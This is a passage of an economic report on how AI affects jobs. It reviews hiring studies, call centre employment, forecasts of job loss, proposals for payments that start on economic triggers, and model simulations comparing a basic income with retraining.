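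The Danish users estimated that they saved 2.8% of their working hours, about an hour in a 37-hour week, which is hardly enough for an employer to dismiss anyone. The study is the most precise of those discussed here, but its records end before AI agents came into wide use. Its comparison of workplaces also misses jobs lost at competitors, as did the studies of firms that bought robots.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, that since late 2022 French firms had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people in their twenties. Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other firms. This resembles the American pattern, although permanent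 staff are much harder to dismiss in France. An Irish government report covered by Gizmodo also found that firms had adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people.

Canadian figures suggest the opposite. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study that used labour force surveys up to August 2026. The study compared hiring rates, the share of workers who were new hires, in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the latest six months.

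| Canadian jobs | Hiring rate before November 2022 | Hiring rate before August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 15–29, low exposure to AI | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Workers aged 15–29, jobs AI could more easily replace | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Coding-intensive jobs | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Youth hiring fell by about a sixth in the jobs that AI affects least and by only a sixteenth in those it could more easily replace. AI seems a more likely cause of the fall in coding jobs, but the hiring rate for those jobs had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting for over-hiring. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) finds that Canada's youth job market is weakest for teenagers, more than 20% of whom were unemployed by mid-2026. Few teenagers compete for the office jobs that language models can do.

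The Bank of Canada did find that the risk of unemployment had risen since 2019 for workers in highly exposed jobs, because unemployed people took longer to find such jobs. That comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the pandemic. Someone who examined only the exposed jobs in Canada could easily mistake a general slump in youth hiring for an effect of AI. The American and French studies guard against this mistake by comparing exposed jobs with others, and in both countries young people did worse in the exposed jobs.

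### Call centres

If AI is starting to replace a whole occupation, it is most likely customer support. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) estimates that global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The eight most recent quarters are the only ones of the 70 since 2009 in which employment was lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs used to grow in line with other office jobs. Since ChatGPT appeared, call centre jobs there have stalled or declined, while other office jobs have kept growing.

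This is the same occupation in which AI helped novices most. A tool can therefore make workers more productive while employers need fewer of them, as the task model predicts when demand for the product does not grow enough.

The decline began in rich countries, so AI may also be moving some of the work abroad. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when AI removes the language barrier. If so, Filipino agents with translation tools are competing with American agents, and some of the jobs lost in America have moved to the Philippines. But Revelio Labs counts workers in all countries, so relocation alone cannot explain the global fall.

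Workers who leave call centres seldom move into better jobs. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who change jobs go into technical support, software and similar work, where their median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These figures cover moves people made without special help, so they do not show what a good training programme could achieve.

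### Who gains within an occupation

The evidence so far is compatible with three accounts of what AI does, which lead to different policies.

| What AI does | Novices | Experienced workers | Total jobs in the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces entry-level skill but complements experience | Firms hire fewer | Demand holds up or rises | Hardly change at first |
| Narrows gaps within the occupation | Output and pay approach those of experts | Lose part of their advantage | Depend on demand |
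| Replaces the occupation | Lose jobs | Lose jobs | Fall |

The payroll records fit the first account best. Firms hire fewer young people for exposed jobs, while older workers keep theirs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, and complements knowledge they gain from practice. The evidence is stronger for replacement than for complementarity, because experienced workers' employment grew about as fast in exposed jobs as elsewhere. Experience also seems to protect people less in occupations with few graduates, where the gap extends to workers up to age 30.

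The customer support experiments fit the second account, but only for output. In the American data, employers hire fewer novices, and starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI. If employers valued novices more because AI made them more productive, they should be hiring more of them or paying them more. An AI assistant that can pass on an expert's knowledge to novices may also be able to apply it without them.

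Only the call centres come close to fitting the third account, but a 5% fall over nearly three years is far from an occupation disappearing.

The first account is a problem for both sides of the basic income debate. Most people still have jobs, so there is not the lasting fall in total demand for labour that the automation argument requires. But the harm falls on educated people starting their careers, whom advocates of training expected to gain. More classroom education may not help them if employers want experience, which people normally get in the jobs that firms have stopped offering.

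### Why the total effect could still grow

A small effect so far is weak evidence about the future, partly because firms are adjusting through hiring. Suppose AI makes half the workers in an occupation unnecessary, but firms stop recruiting instead of dismissing anyone. If a tenth of the workers leave each year, employment falls by 10% in the first year and takes more than six years to halve. During that time the records would show a steady decline and few layoffs, even though demand for workers had halved at the start.

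Employment may also respond suddenly to better AI. Suppose a clerk's answer to a letter costs $4, while an AI system's answer costs $1 plus $20 for each mistake. If the system makes mistakes in half its answers, the average answer costs $11. If it improves to one mistake in five answers, the cost falls to $5, and the firm still keeps its clerks. A further, smaller improvement to one in ten cuts the cost to $3, which is less than a clerk's, and puts all the clerks' jobs at risk. Firms have different costs and would switch at different times, so national employment would fall more gradually.

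Use of AI is also still spreading. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (June 2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) still judged adoption modest and thought it too early to determine the total effect on jobs.

These arguments explain why a large effect could follow a small one, but the same records are also consistent with no large effect ever coming. The speed of AI progress is not a reliable guide to the speed of job losses either. Between 2023 and 2024, the best AI score on a software engineering test rose from 4.4% to 71.7%, yet Danish earnings and hours did not change, and in the United States the gap among young workers widened by only four points in the year to June 2026.

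## Forecasts of job loss and the policies tied to them

People who want a basic income because of AI mostly worry about job losses far larger than employment records show so far, so they rely on forecasts. Forecasts are weaker evidence than records because nobody can check a forecast until its date has passed. Some of the best-known forecasters also sell AI.

### How 47% became 9%

The most famous number in the debate comes from Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, who estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk from computers. They got there in four steps:

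1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one as automatable or not.
2. They scored occupations on nine variables from the O*NET database. These measured how much a job needed three things that computers did badly: handling objects in messy surroundings, creativity and social intelligence.
3. An algorithm learned how the scores related to the labels, and then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
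4. They added up the jobs in all occupations with a probability above 70%.

The result depends on the 70 labels, which Frey and Osborne called subjective. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* also criticises them. Osborne says the researchers tested the algorithm by repeatedly splitting the 70 occupations at random, training it on half and having it predict the labels of the rest. This shows that the algorithm could reproduce the researchers' opinions, but it doesn't check whether those opinions were right.

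In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) objected to Frey and Osborne's method because people with the same job title do different tasks. If that method gives bookkeepers a probability of automation above 70%, all 100 bookkeepers in a town count as at high risk. But if 80 of them also spend much of the week advising clients, a method that scores each person's own tasks might count only the other 20. Using this approach in 21 countries, Arntz and colleagues found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

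A later OECD study of 32 countries also scored tasks within jobs. It gave 14% of jobs a probability of automation above 70% and another 32% a probability between 50% and 70%, according to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018). Counting every job above 50% would have raised the OECD's headline figure to 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's. Frey and Osborne's figure would also have been higher with that cut-off, so the two methods do disagree, but how alarming the figures look depends in large part on the cut-off researchers choose.

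Frey and Osborne thought the change might take a decade or two. Thirteen years later, American unemployment is a little over 4%. Their ranking of jobs also looks less accurate now. They gave fashion designers and public relations specialists as examples of workers whose creativity and social intelligence would protect them, and dishwashers as an example of workers at risk. Generative AI can now do much of the work of designers and public relations specialists, and restaurants still employ people to wash dishes.

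### From automatable jobs to unemployment

The 47% figure estimates the share of jobs that could be automated, not future unemployment, so low unemployment does not refute it. An automatable job leaves someone out of work only if the machine is cheaper than the worker, the firm adopts it, sales grow too little to keep the worker on, and the worker does not find another job.

The effect on unemployment depends most on how long displaced workers take to find another job. Suppose machines could do 47% of jobs within 20 years, and firms automate half of those jobs at a steady pace. About 1.2% of workers then lose their jobs to machines each year. If each of them takes six months to find another job, this adds about 0.6 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If each takes three years, it adds about 3.5 points. It adds the full 23.5 points only if none of them finds another job or retires.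 The same forecast is therefore compatible with either a manageable burden on unemployment insurance or the collapse that many advocates of a basic income expect.

Official forecasts can be much milder. Mureithi reports that Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's Federal Employment Agency, thinks AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and that a similar number of new jobs may emerge. That is about 53,000 lost jobs a year in a country with roughly 46 million workers. If this forecast is right, the difficulty is moving people between jobs, and the first premise of the automation argument fails.

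### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil (2026) sorts current forecasters into three camps. The alarmed camp expects AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. The patient camp expects the change to take several decades. The excited camp expects AI to create more work than it destroys. Tawil traces their disagreement to different views of how quickly AI will improve and spread through firms, and how much new work it will create.

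Two tests from March 2026 gave very different impressions of how well AI can do professional work. OpenAI's GDPval consists of professional tasks that take a person seven hours on average. Expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a human's 83% of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take several days, and the best AI system completed only about 4% of them to a professional standard. Success at well-defined tasks evidently did not carry over to whole projects.

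The patient camp's argument about AI's ability has weakened since then. Tawil cites the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in support. Frontier models scored under 1% on it when it launched in March, but by November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Tawil also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

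The arguments that automation will be adopted slowly have held up better. If a system is right 99% of the time and nobody knows which 1% is wrong, a person may still have to check everything. Factories took more than 40 years to reorganise around electricity.

The best-known alarming forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. In 2025 he also suggested that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years, which would take much more job loss than the first forecast. In the American payroll records, people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI held under 6% of jobs. Even if half of them lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise by about three percentage points. "Entry-level" may cover more people than this, but for unemployment to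 reach 10%, AI would probably have to displace many experienced workers too, and the records show no sign of that yet.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed recent survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy in each case. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average.

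| United States | 2025 | Economists, 2050 | Economists, 2050, if progress is rapid | AI experts, 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment rate | About 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |

These forecasts are medians. Much of the fall in the first row comes from an ageing population. Even with slow progress, economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall to 59.2%. The difference between 59.2% and 55% of 270 million adults is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. Losing that many jobs would be serious, but most adults would still be in the labour force, even with machines that outperform them at most tasks.

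The economists' forecasts also varied widely around the medians. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probabilities for 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80% of the distribution ran from about 45% to about 65% of adults in the labour force. At 45%, tens of millions of people would have left work, while 65% would mean no loss at all. Most of the disagreement about the long run was about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI would improve. So even if people alarmed about AI are right about the technology, economists will not necessarily agree with them about jobs.

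Only about 3% of invited experts completed the survey, and it closed before most of this year's progress. Their estimate of the chance of rapid progress may therefore look too low now, but the forecasts that assume rapid progress are less affected.

Surveys of AI researchers are also sensitive to wording. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues (2024), in which the median estimate for when AI would outperform humans at all tasks was 2047. The median estimate for the full automation of all occupations was 2116. If machines can do every task better, they can presumably do every job, so the gap of nearly 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

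Economists' policy preferences match their forecasts. About 72% of them supported retraining for displaced workers, and 37% supported a basic income of $1,000 a month funded by a 15% value-added tax. In the public sample, 48% supported the basic income and 30% opposed it. Karger and colleagues asked about these policies without specifying a scenario, so the answers mostly reflect a future in which work remains plentiful. Some respondents wrote that rapid progress would overwhelm retraining or make a basic income inevitable.

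### Policies matched to forecasts

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explicitly ties the choice of policy to forecasts of job loss. Amodei recommends that governments start with better data and with measures that keep people in work, such as wage insurance, training grants and tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs. If AI greatly and permanently lowers demand for labour, Amodei thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary, possibly through a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

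A companion framework from Anthropic (2026) puts rough numbers on this. At about 5% unemployment, it proposes the lighter measures and investment accounts for all Americans. At about 10%, it adds longer unemployment insurance and payments to people whose benefits have run out. It considers a basic income only if unemployment exceeds historical peaks, as one of several options that Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate". Anthropic also warns that some early measures could do harm later, because they tie income more closely to employment.

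The most extreme forecast comes from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and whom Knight quotes as predicting that work will be optional within 20 years, and perhaps within 10. In April 2026 Musk called for a "universal high income" paid by federal cheque, and argued that it would not cause inflation because machines would produce so much, according to Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*. He has not named an amount. Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year. At that rate, $5,000 a month would cost $18.5 trillion, or about 60% of the current American economy. Even in the economists' rapid scenario, that payment would take a third of national output in 2050, so Musk's proposal needs far more growth than the scenario provides.

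In a May 2026 interview that Knight describes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, no longer considered fixed cash payments enough on their own. He favoured giving citizens a stake through public wealth funds or shares of computing power. Such a stake requires less forecasting than a fixed payment because its payouts rise and fall with AI profits. It would therefore be a poor safety net if AI destroyed jobs without producing large profits.

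Bourne (2026), in *Debatable*, thinks the whole discussion is premature. American unemployment was 4.3% at the time, and Bourne expects people to move into other work as machines improve, because humans will keep a comparative advantage in something. That is a good reason not to start paying trillions of dollars now, but it does not show that the new work will pay enough to live on. Reason objects that a generous income would encourage people to stay at home just when they need to look for new kinds of work.

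Government officials have been more tentative. Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, wants "some sort of UBI" together with lifelong learning so that people can retrain (Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in November that a basic income had many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about such questions (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026, *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze*). His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, is more favourable to the idea. None of the three has proposed an amount or a date.

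Amodei, Musk and Altman all run companies that sell AI, and Stockwood is a longtime technology investor. A forecast that AI will soon replace half of junior office staff also advertises AI's value to employers and shareholders. Their financial interests are mixed, since taxes on AI companies would cost Anthropic money. Still, their forecasts deserve no more weight than the evidence they offer. The same applies to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim, quoted by Tawil, that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

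### Payments that start automatically

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, has proposed an "AI Dividend" that does not depend on settling these disputes first. Bores told Semafor that the payments would start automatically on "clear economic triggers". A tax on AI usage and public stakes in the leading AI companies would fund them. If Amodei is right, people would get money without waiting for Congress to act, while the payments would never start if Bourne's view proves correct.

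The economist Ioana Marinescu gives a reason to decide on policy early, while nobody knows who will gain from AI and who will lose. She told Rogelberg that once the winners know who they are, they may ask why they should pay for other people's problems.

The United States already has a small version of this. Since 1970 a federal programme has extended unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

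A trigger for AI is harder to design, because it has to distinguish lasting automation from an ordinary recession. American unemployment passed 10% in April 2020 because of the pandemic. Unemployment could also stay low while AI removes jobs, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. In the economists' rapid scenario, ten million jobs disappear and unemployment reaches only 6%, so a 10% trigger would not go off. Anthropic recommends that governments also watch wages, labour force participation and the labour share.

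The labour share is more directly relevant to the automation argument, but it moves slowly. Economists expect it to be 52% in 2050 if AI progress is slow. If progress is rapid, they expect 52% in 2030 and 45% in 2050. If payments were set to begin when the share fell to 48%, they would start only in the rapid case, and not until about 2041 if the share fell steadily. A higher threshold would start payments sooner, but might do so when AI had changed little.

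A payment that grows gradually would be less risky than one that depends entirely on a single threshold. For example, a government could pay each adult $100 a month for every percentage point by which the labour share fell below 55%. Under the economists' forecast for rapid progress, the payment would be $300 a month in 2030 and $1,000 in 2050. With slow progress, it would reach $300 by 2050.

The losses that AI seems to have caused among young workers so far would not have shown up in any national average. Setting a trigger also doesn't settle what kind of help should follow. Anthropic would extend insurance for people who have lost jobs once unemployment reaches 10%, but a legislature could just as easily use the same threshold to start retraining or a basic income.

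## Simulations that compare a basic income with retraining

No country has permanently introduced a basic income, so nobody has observed how one would change work, saving and wages across a whole economy. Economists estimate these effects with computer models, and a few have modelled retraining too. Their results differ widely, partly because they make different assumptions about who pays.

### Gross and net cost

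Suppose a country has five adults, A to E. E owns the country's businesses and lives on the profits, and the others live on wages. The government pays each adult $10,000 a year and funds this with a flat tax on all income. Figures in the table are in thousands of dollars.

| Adult | Income before automation | Tax at 20% | Net gain | Income after automation | Tax at 20% | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
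| A | 0 | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| B | 20 | 4 | +6 | 20 | 4 | +6 |
| C | 40 | 8 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| D | 60 | 12 | −2 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| E | 130 | 26 | −16 | 230 | 46 | −36 |

The gross cost is $50,000, which is 20% of the country's total income of $250,000. But most of the money goes back to the people who paid it. Before automation, the net cost is $18,000, which is how much more D and E together pay than they receive. A, B and C gain that amount.

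Now suppose machines take over the jobs of C and D, and their earnings go to E. Total income hasn't changed, so the tax rate is still 20%. The net cost doubles to $36,000, and E pays all of it. Profits now provide $46,000 of the $50,000 in tax, up from $26,000. A government that could tax only wages would have needed a rate of 42% before automation. Afterwards no rate would raise enough, because only $20,000 of wages is left. Even with the payment, C's income after tax drops from $42,000 to $10,000.

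Published estimates usually give the gross cost. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* reports an estimate that $10,000 a year for each American would cost $3 trillion, or about three-quarters of the federal budget, which implies a budget of $4 trillion. Federal spending is now closer to $7 trillion. Bourne's figure of $3.7 trillion for $1,000 a month is also a gross cost. If American incomes followed the same pattern as the five adults', a $3 trillion programme would move about $1.1 trillion between people, or $2.2 trillion after automation.

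Advocates are right that the net figure better measures how much people lose to others, but it omits the tax's effect on the incentive to work. In the example, everyone who works keeps 20 cents less of each extra dollar, including C, who gains from the policy before automation. If people respond by earning 10% less, total income falls to $225,000, and the tax rate has to rise to 22.2% to fund the same basic income. A negative income tax with the same effect on each household would discourage work just as much.

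### How a calibrated model works

A calibrated model is a set of equations that describe how households and firms make decisions. Economists choose the numbers in the equations so that the model reproduces facts about a real economy. For example, they may adjust how much the simulated households dislike work until they work about as many hours as real ones. Then they add a policy to the model and calculate its effects. In a general equilibrium model, wages, prices, taxes and investment all adjust, so if a training course produces thousands of new nurses, nurses' pay may fall.

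Economists usually report changes in welfare as percentages of consumption. A gain of 2% means the policy is worth as much to a person as consuming 2% more for life. This measure includes free time as well as money, so people can be better off even if they earn less.

A model can match today's economy and still be wrong about the effects of a policy nobody has tried. Its results follow from its assumptions, and only other evidence can show whether those assumptions are right.

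### Where routine workers went

*The Macroeconomics of Automation* (Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues, 2021) makes the most direct comparison of a basic income with retraining. It begins with American survey data on men aged 18 to 65 without a college degree. The share of these men in routine jobs, such as factory, office and sales work, fell by 17% between 1989 and 2017.

Few men without degrees moved up into professional and managerial jobs, and the share in those jobs fell slightly, from 14.7% to 13.8%. The share in low-paid service jobs rose from 11.1% to 14.3%, and the share neither working nor looking for work rose from 15.1% to 23.1%. About two-thirds of the decline in routine work corresponds to men leaving the labour force and a third to men in service jobs. Women without degrees followed a similar pattern after 2001.

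These figures compare different people in different years, and more men had degrees by 2017, so those without one may have been less able on average than before. To check this, Jaimovich and colleagues compared two generations of men aged about 29 with similarly low scores on a test of cognitive ability. The share in routine jobs fell from 60% in the earlier generation to 50% in the later one. This time, about half of the decline was matched by a rise in the share in service jobs and half by a rise in the share without work.

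The data support the second premise of the automation argument, that people who lose work cannot move into the jobs that machines make more valuable. They conflict with the evidence from Germany, where many factory workers found better jobs at the same plant. But imports also destroyed routine jobs, so the data don't show how much of the decline machines caused, or what these men could have done with good training.

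### Five programmes on the same budget

In Jaimovich and colleagues' model, highly skilled people do professional work and own all the firms. Everyone else owns nothing and chooses between routine work, service work and living on government benefits. The model represents automation as a 68% fall in the price of machines that can replace routine workers, the same as the fall in the price of information technology between 1989 and 2017. This reduces routine employment among the less skilled by 10%, which is more than half of the actual fall.

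Automation raises the welfare of professionals most, by 27%. People who stay in routine jobs lose 9.4%, those who leave the labour force lose 4.8%, and those who move to service jobs lose 3.4%. People who were already in service jobs gain 3%.

Jaimovich and colleagues then tested five programmes with the same initial cost, all funded by higher taxes on professionals' earnings. The table gives percentage changes for groups of people, based on what they were doing before the programme began.

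| Programme | GDP | Welfare: routine workers | Welfare: service workers | Welfare: outside the labour force | Welfare: professionals | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the least skilled for service jobs | +0.72 | −0.20 | −2.29 | +0.32 | +1.09 | +0.06 |
| College-type retraining for able routine workers | +0.44 | +1.38 | +0.38 | +0.01 | −1.06 | +0.14 |
| Basic income | −0.24 | +0.32 | +0.30 | +0.80 | −0.50 | +0.17 |
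| Higher benefits for people outside the labour force | −0.46 | +0.56 | +0.37 | +2.32 | −1.34 | +0.33 |
| Lower taxes on less skilled workers | 0.00 | +0.46 | +0.55 | 0.00 | −0.36 | +0.10 |

The first programme retrains everyone outside the labour force. Its assumed effect comes from a study of a federal programme for workers who lost jobs to trade. For every 100 people it trains, about six take a job, and those who go into service work gain 5.7% in welfare. But they compete with existing service workers, whose pay falls by about 2%. Existing workers who stay in service jobs lose 2.3% of their welfare, and about one service worker leaves the labour force for every six trainees who enter it. Professionals gain because the new workers make professional work more productive and the government has fewer people to support.

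This is the clearest case against judging a training programme only by its trainees' results. The trainees do well and GDP rises, but some of the poorest workers in the country become worse off. The training is also expensive for what it achieves. At the 2017 American income per head of about $60,000, it costs $8,700 per person, or roughly $180,000 for each person it adds to the workforce.

College-type retraining has the opposite effect on inequality. It costs much more per person, and Jaimovich and colleagues assume that only 29% of students graduate, so the same budget trains about a fifteenth as many people. The graduates compete with professionals, whose wages fall by 1.6%, while the remaining routine workers face less competition. The graduates gain only about 2%, because the programme selects the more able routine workers, who were already earning fairly well.

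The basic income lowers GDP, partly because professionals work less when their taxes rise, and partly because some less skilled people stop working. But it raises average welfare more than either kind of retraining does. This average counts a 1% gain for a poor person as much as a 1% gain for a rich one. A hundred dollars is a larger percentage of a poor person's consumption, so redistribution can raise the average even if output falls. Higher benefits for people outside the labour force raise average welfare twice as much as a basic income does, although they reduce GDP the most.

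The result for retraining also depends on how long the new skills last. In their main analysis, Jaimovich and colleagues assume that the skills are permanent. If the skills fade by 15% a year, average welfare falls by 0.16% with the first programme and 0.13% with the college programme. Technology that quickly makes skills outdated would therefore weaken the case for retraining. In the model, machines can replace only routine workers and always make professionals more valuable, which may not hold for AI.

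Another limit of the comparison, not shown in the table, is that the basic income is very small. The training is a single expense of 3.4% of one year's GDP, so a permanent basic income with the same total cost can spend only 0.13% of GDP a year, or about $80 a person. The simulation can show which of two small programmes does more with the same money, but nobody proposes a basic income of $80 a year, and the effects of a large one may not be proportional.

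A government also couldn't simply scale up the retraining, because the first programme already trains everyone outside the labour force, and more than nine in ten of them still don't find work. Retraining helps a minority to earn more, whereas a basic income gives something to everyone, including the people whom training doesn't help, so the two are poor substitutes for each other.

### When children's skills respond

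Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income*, simulated a substantial basic income. They found large welfare losses, mainly because parents invest less in their children's skills. The figures below, including those on automation, come from the revised January 2021 version of their earlier working paper.

The payment is $5,500 a year for each adult, in 2000 dollars, which puts a couple with no other income at about the poverty line. It costs 17% of GDP before taxes recover any of it. Households that earn less than about $32,000, or half the average, receive more than they pay in tax on their earnings. The average tax on an extra dollar of earnings rises from 36 cents to 54 cents at first and eventually to 57 cents.

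Over their whole lives, people in the model decide whether to go to college, work, save, raise children and retire. They can borrow only a limited amount, and they sometimes lose all their earnings for at least four years. A basic income could help them by protecting them when they lose work, making college easier to afford and giving parents more money to spend on their children.

Adults alive when the payments begin gain 1% on average. Those without a college degree gain 3%, while graduates lose 3.1%. Later generations do much worse. In the long run, GDP is 12.9% lower, the capital stock is 20.2% lower, and the share of people with degrees falls by 3.7 percentage points. Someone who did not know which family they would be born into would give up about 9% of lifetime consumption to be born in the economy without the basic income.

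Parents spend half as much money and 29% less time on developing their children's skills. Daruich and Fernández separated the causes by adding them one at a time:

- If a single generation receives the payment and nobody pays extra tax, parents spend 22% more money and 7% more time on their children.
- If every later generation receives it too, still without extra tax, parents spend 18% less money and 27% less time, because their children will have an income whatever their skills.
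- If taxes rise to pay for it, the fall in spending grows to 50%, because skilled work now pays less and parents have less to spend.

A short trial resembles the first case, so it could show parents investing more in their children even if a permanent programme would lead them to invest less.

The second step is also the most doubtful part of the model. Daruich and Fernández checked the model against a study of an American tax credit, in which extra income for poor families improved their children's test scores, and it gave similar results. But this check only tests what parents do with more money, not whether they would read less to a four-year-old because that child will receive a basic income as an adult. The estimates also leave out single parents and people who did not finish high school, many of whom would gain from the payment.

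The size of the loss depends on how the basic income is funded. If a flat tax on earnings replaces the existing progressive one, later generations lose 1.9% instead of 9.1%. With a higher tax on consumption, they gain 0.5%, while current adults lose 1.0%. That gain comes from the change in taxes. If the same rise in the consumption tax were used to cut taxes on earnings instead of paying a basic income, later generations would gain 5.9%. The published article concludes that the welfare losses persist under various ways of financing the payment.

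Daruich and Fernández then represented automation in a simple way, by raising the risk of a long spell without work. In the original model, 3.3% of workers aged up to about 40 suffer such a spell over the next 28 years. They raised this figure in steps to 30%, with the risk for graduates less than half that for other workers.

| Workers who lose their jobs over about 30 years | Effect of a basic income on current adults | Effect on people born in the long run |
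|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | +1.0% | −9.1% |
| 10% | +1.7% | −10.0% |
| 20% | +2.0% | −11.8% |
| 30% | +2.3% | −13.1% |

Automation makes a basic income more valuable to current adults, who chose their education and savings before the risk of job loss increased. But it makes the policy worse for later generations, because fewer people have earnings to tax. Daruich and Fernández conclude that a basic income may be useful during a transition but harmful as a permanent policy.

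The simulation leaves out much of what advocates of a basic income expect from automation. Machines destroy jobs, but no group of machine owners earns a growing share of income that the government could tax. In the example of the five adults, C and D lose their earnings, but E does not receive them. The simulation shows that a basic income funded from wages becomes harder to sustain as work disappears, but it does not test whether the owners of machines could pay for one.

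### Taxing the owners

Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, took the opposite approach. Their model has workers, who own no capital and spend everything they receive, and entrepreneurs, who own all the capital and do no paid work. Workers are the majority and vote for the taxes that suit them best. Only workers receive the payment, so the paper calls it a partial basic income.

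In the long run, workers choose to tax capital at 45% and wages at 9%, compared with actual American averages of about 32% and 23%. These taxes pay workers 14.6% of GDP. Workers stop at 45% because a higher tax on capital would lead entrepreneurs to invest less, which would lower workers' wages.

Automation raises the share of tasks that machines do from 50% to 62% and lowers the labour share from 60% to 50%. Output nearly doubles, wages rise by 69%, and the payment grows to 18.2% of GDP. With the years of adjustment included, automation raises workers' welfare by 26% and entrepreneurs' by 66%.

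Workers vote to cut the capital tax temporarily while this happens, even though their payments shrink at first. The lower tax speeds up investment, which raises wages sooner. But the cut makes workers only 0.7 percentage points better off than an unchanged tax would, while entrepreneurs gain an extra 21.6 points. Workers give up some income at first for more later, whereas entrepreneurs gain throughout. Atolia and colleagues suggest this may help explain why many technology entrepreneurs like the idea of a basic income.

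Workers in this model also have no reason to tax robots more than other capital. They want production to be as efficient as possible because they receive part of the gains through the payment. This result assumes that workers are identical and can move freely between tasks, so a welder who cannot become a technician might well vote for a robot tax.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about taxing automation because it includes the sales that firms lose when workers have less to spend. Suppose one of ten firms can save $8 by automating a task, and the worker who loses the job then spends $10 less, spread evenly over all ten firms. The firm loses only $1 in sales, so it automates, although the ten firms together end up $2 worse off. A basic income supports the worker's spending, but the firm receives its share of that spending whether or not it automates. The payment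 therefore raises living standards without changing how much firms automate, while a tax on automation would change it.

### A basic income that leaves no group worse off

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2021) reach the most favourable result in *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation*. Their model divides the world into 17 regions and people into three skill levels. Firms adopt new machines when doing so is profitable, and capital moves where it earns most.

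If automation continues at its past rate, American GDP in 2050 is 5.1% higher than it would be without further automation. Highly skilled Americans born in 2020 are 24.2% better off over their lives, but the least skilled are 12.8% worse off.

Benzell and colleagues calculated the smallest basic income that would leave no age or skill group worse off than without automation. Its cost rises to 5.1% of GDP in 2050, when each adult receives about $650 a month in 2017 dollars, and later falls to 3.9%. The government borrows to pay for the first 20 years, so that people close to retirement don't bear too much of the cost. It then raises income tax rates by 10 to 14 percentage points for highly skilled workers and by 3.5 to 5 points for middle-skilled workers, because highly skilled workers alone do not earn enough to pay for the basic income. Ye and Benzell present this as a policy proposal in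 *A Pareto-improving UBI For Global Automation*.

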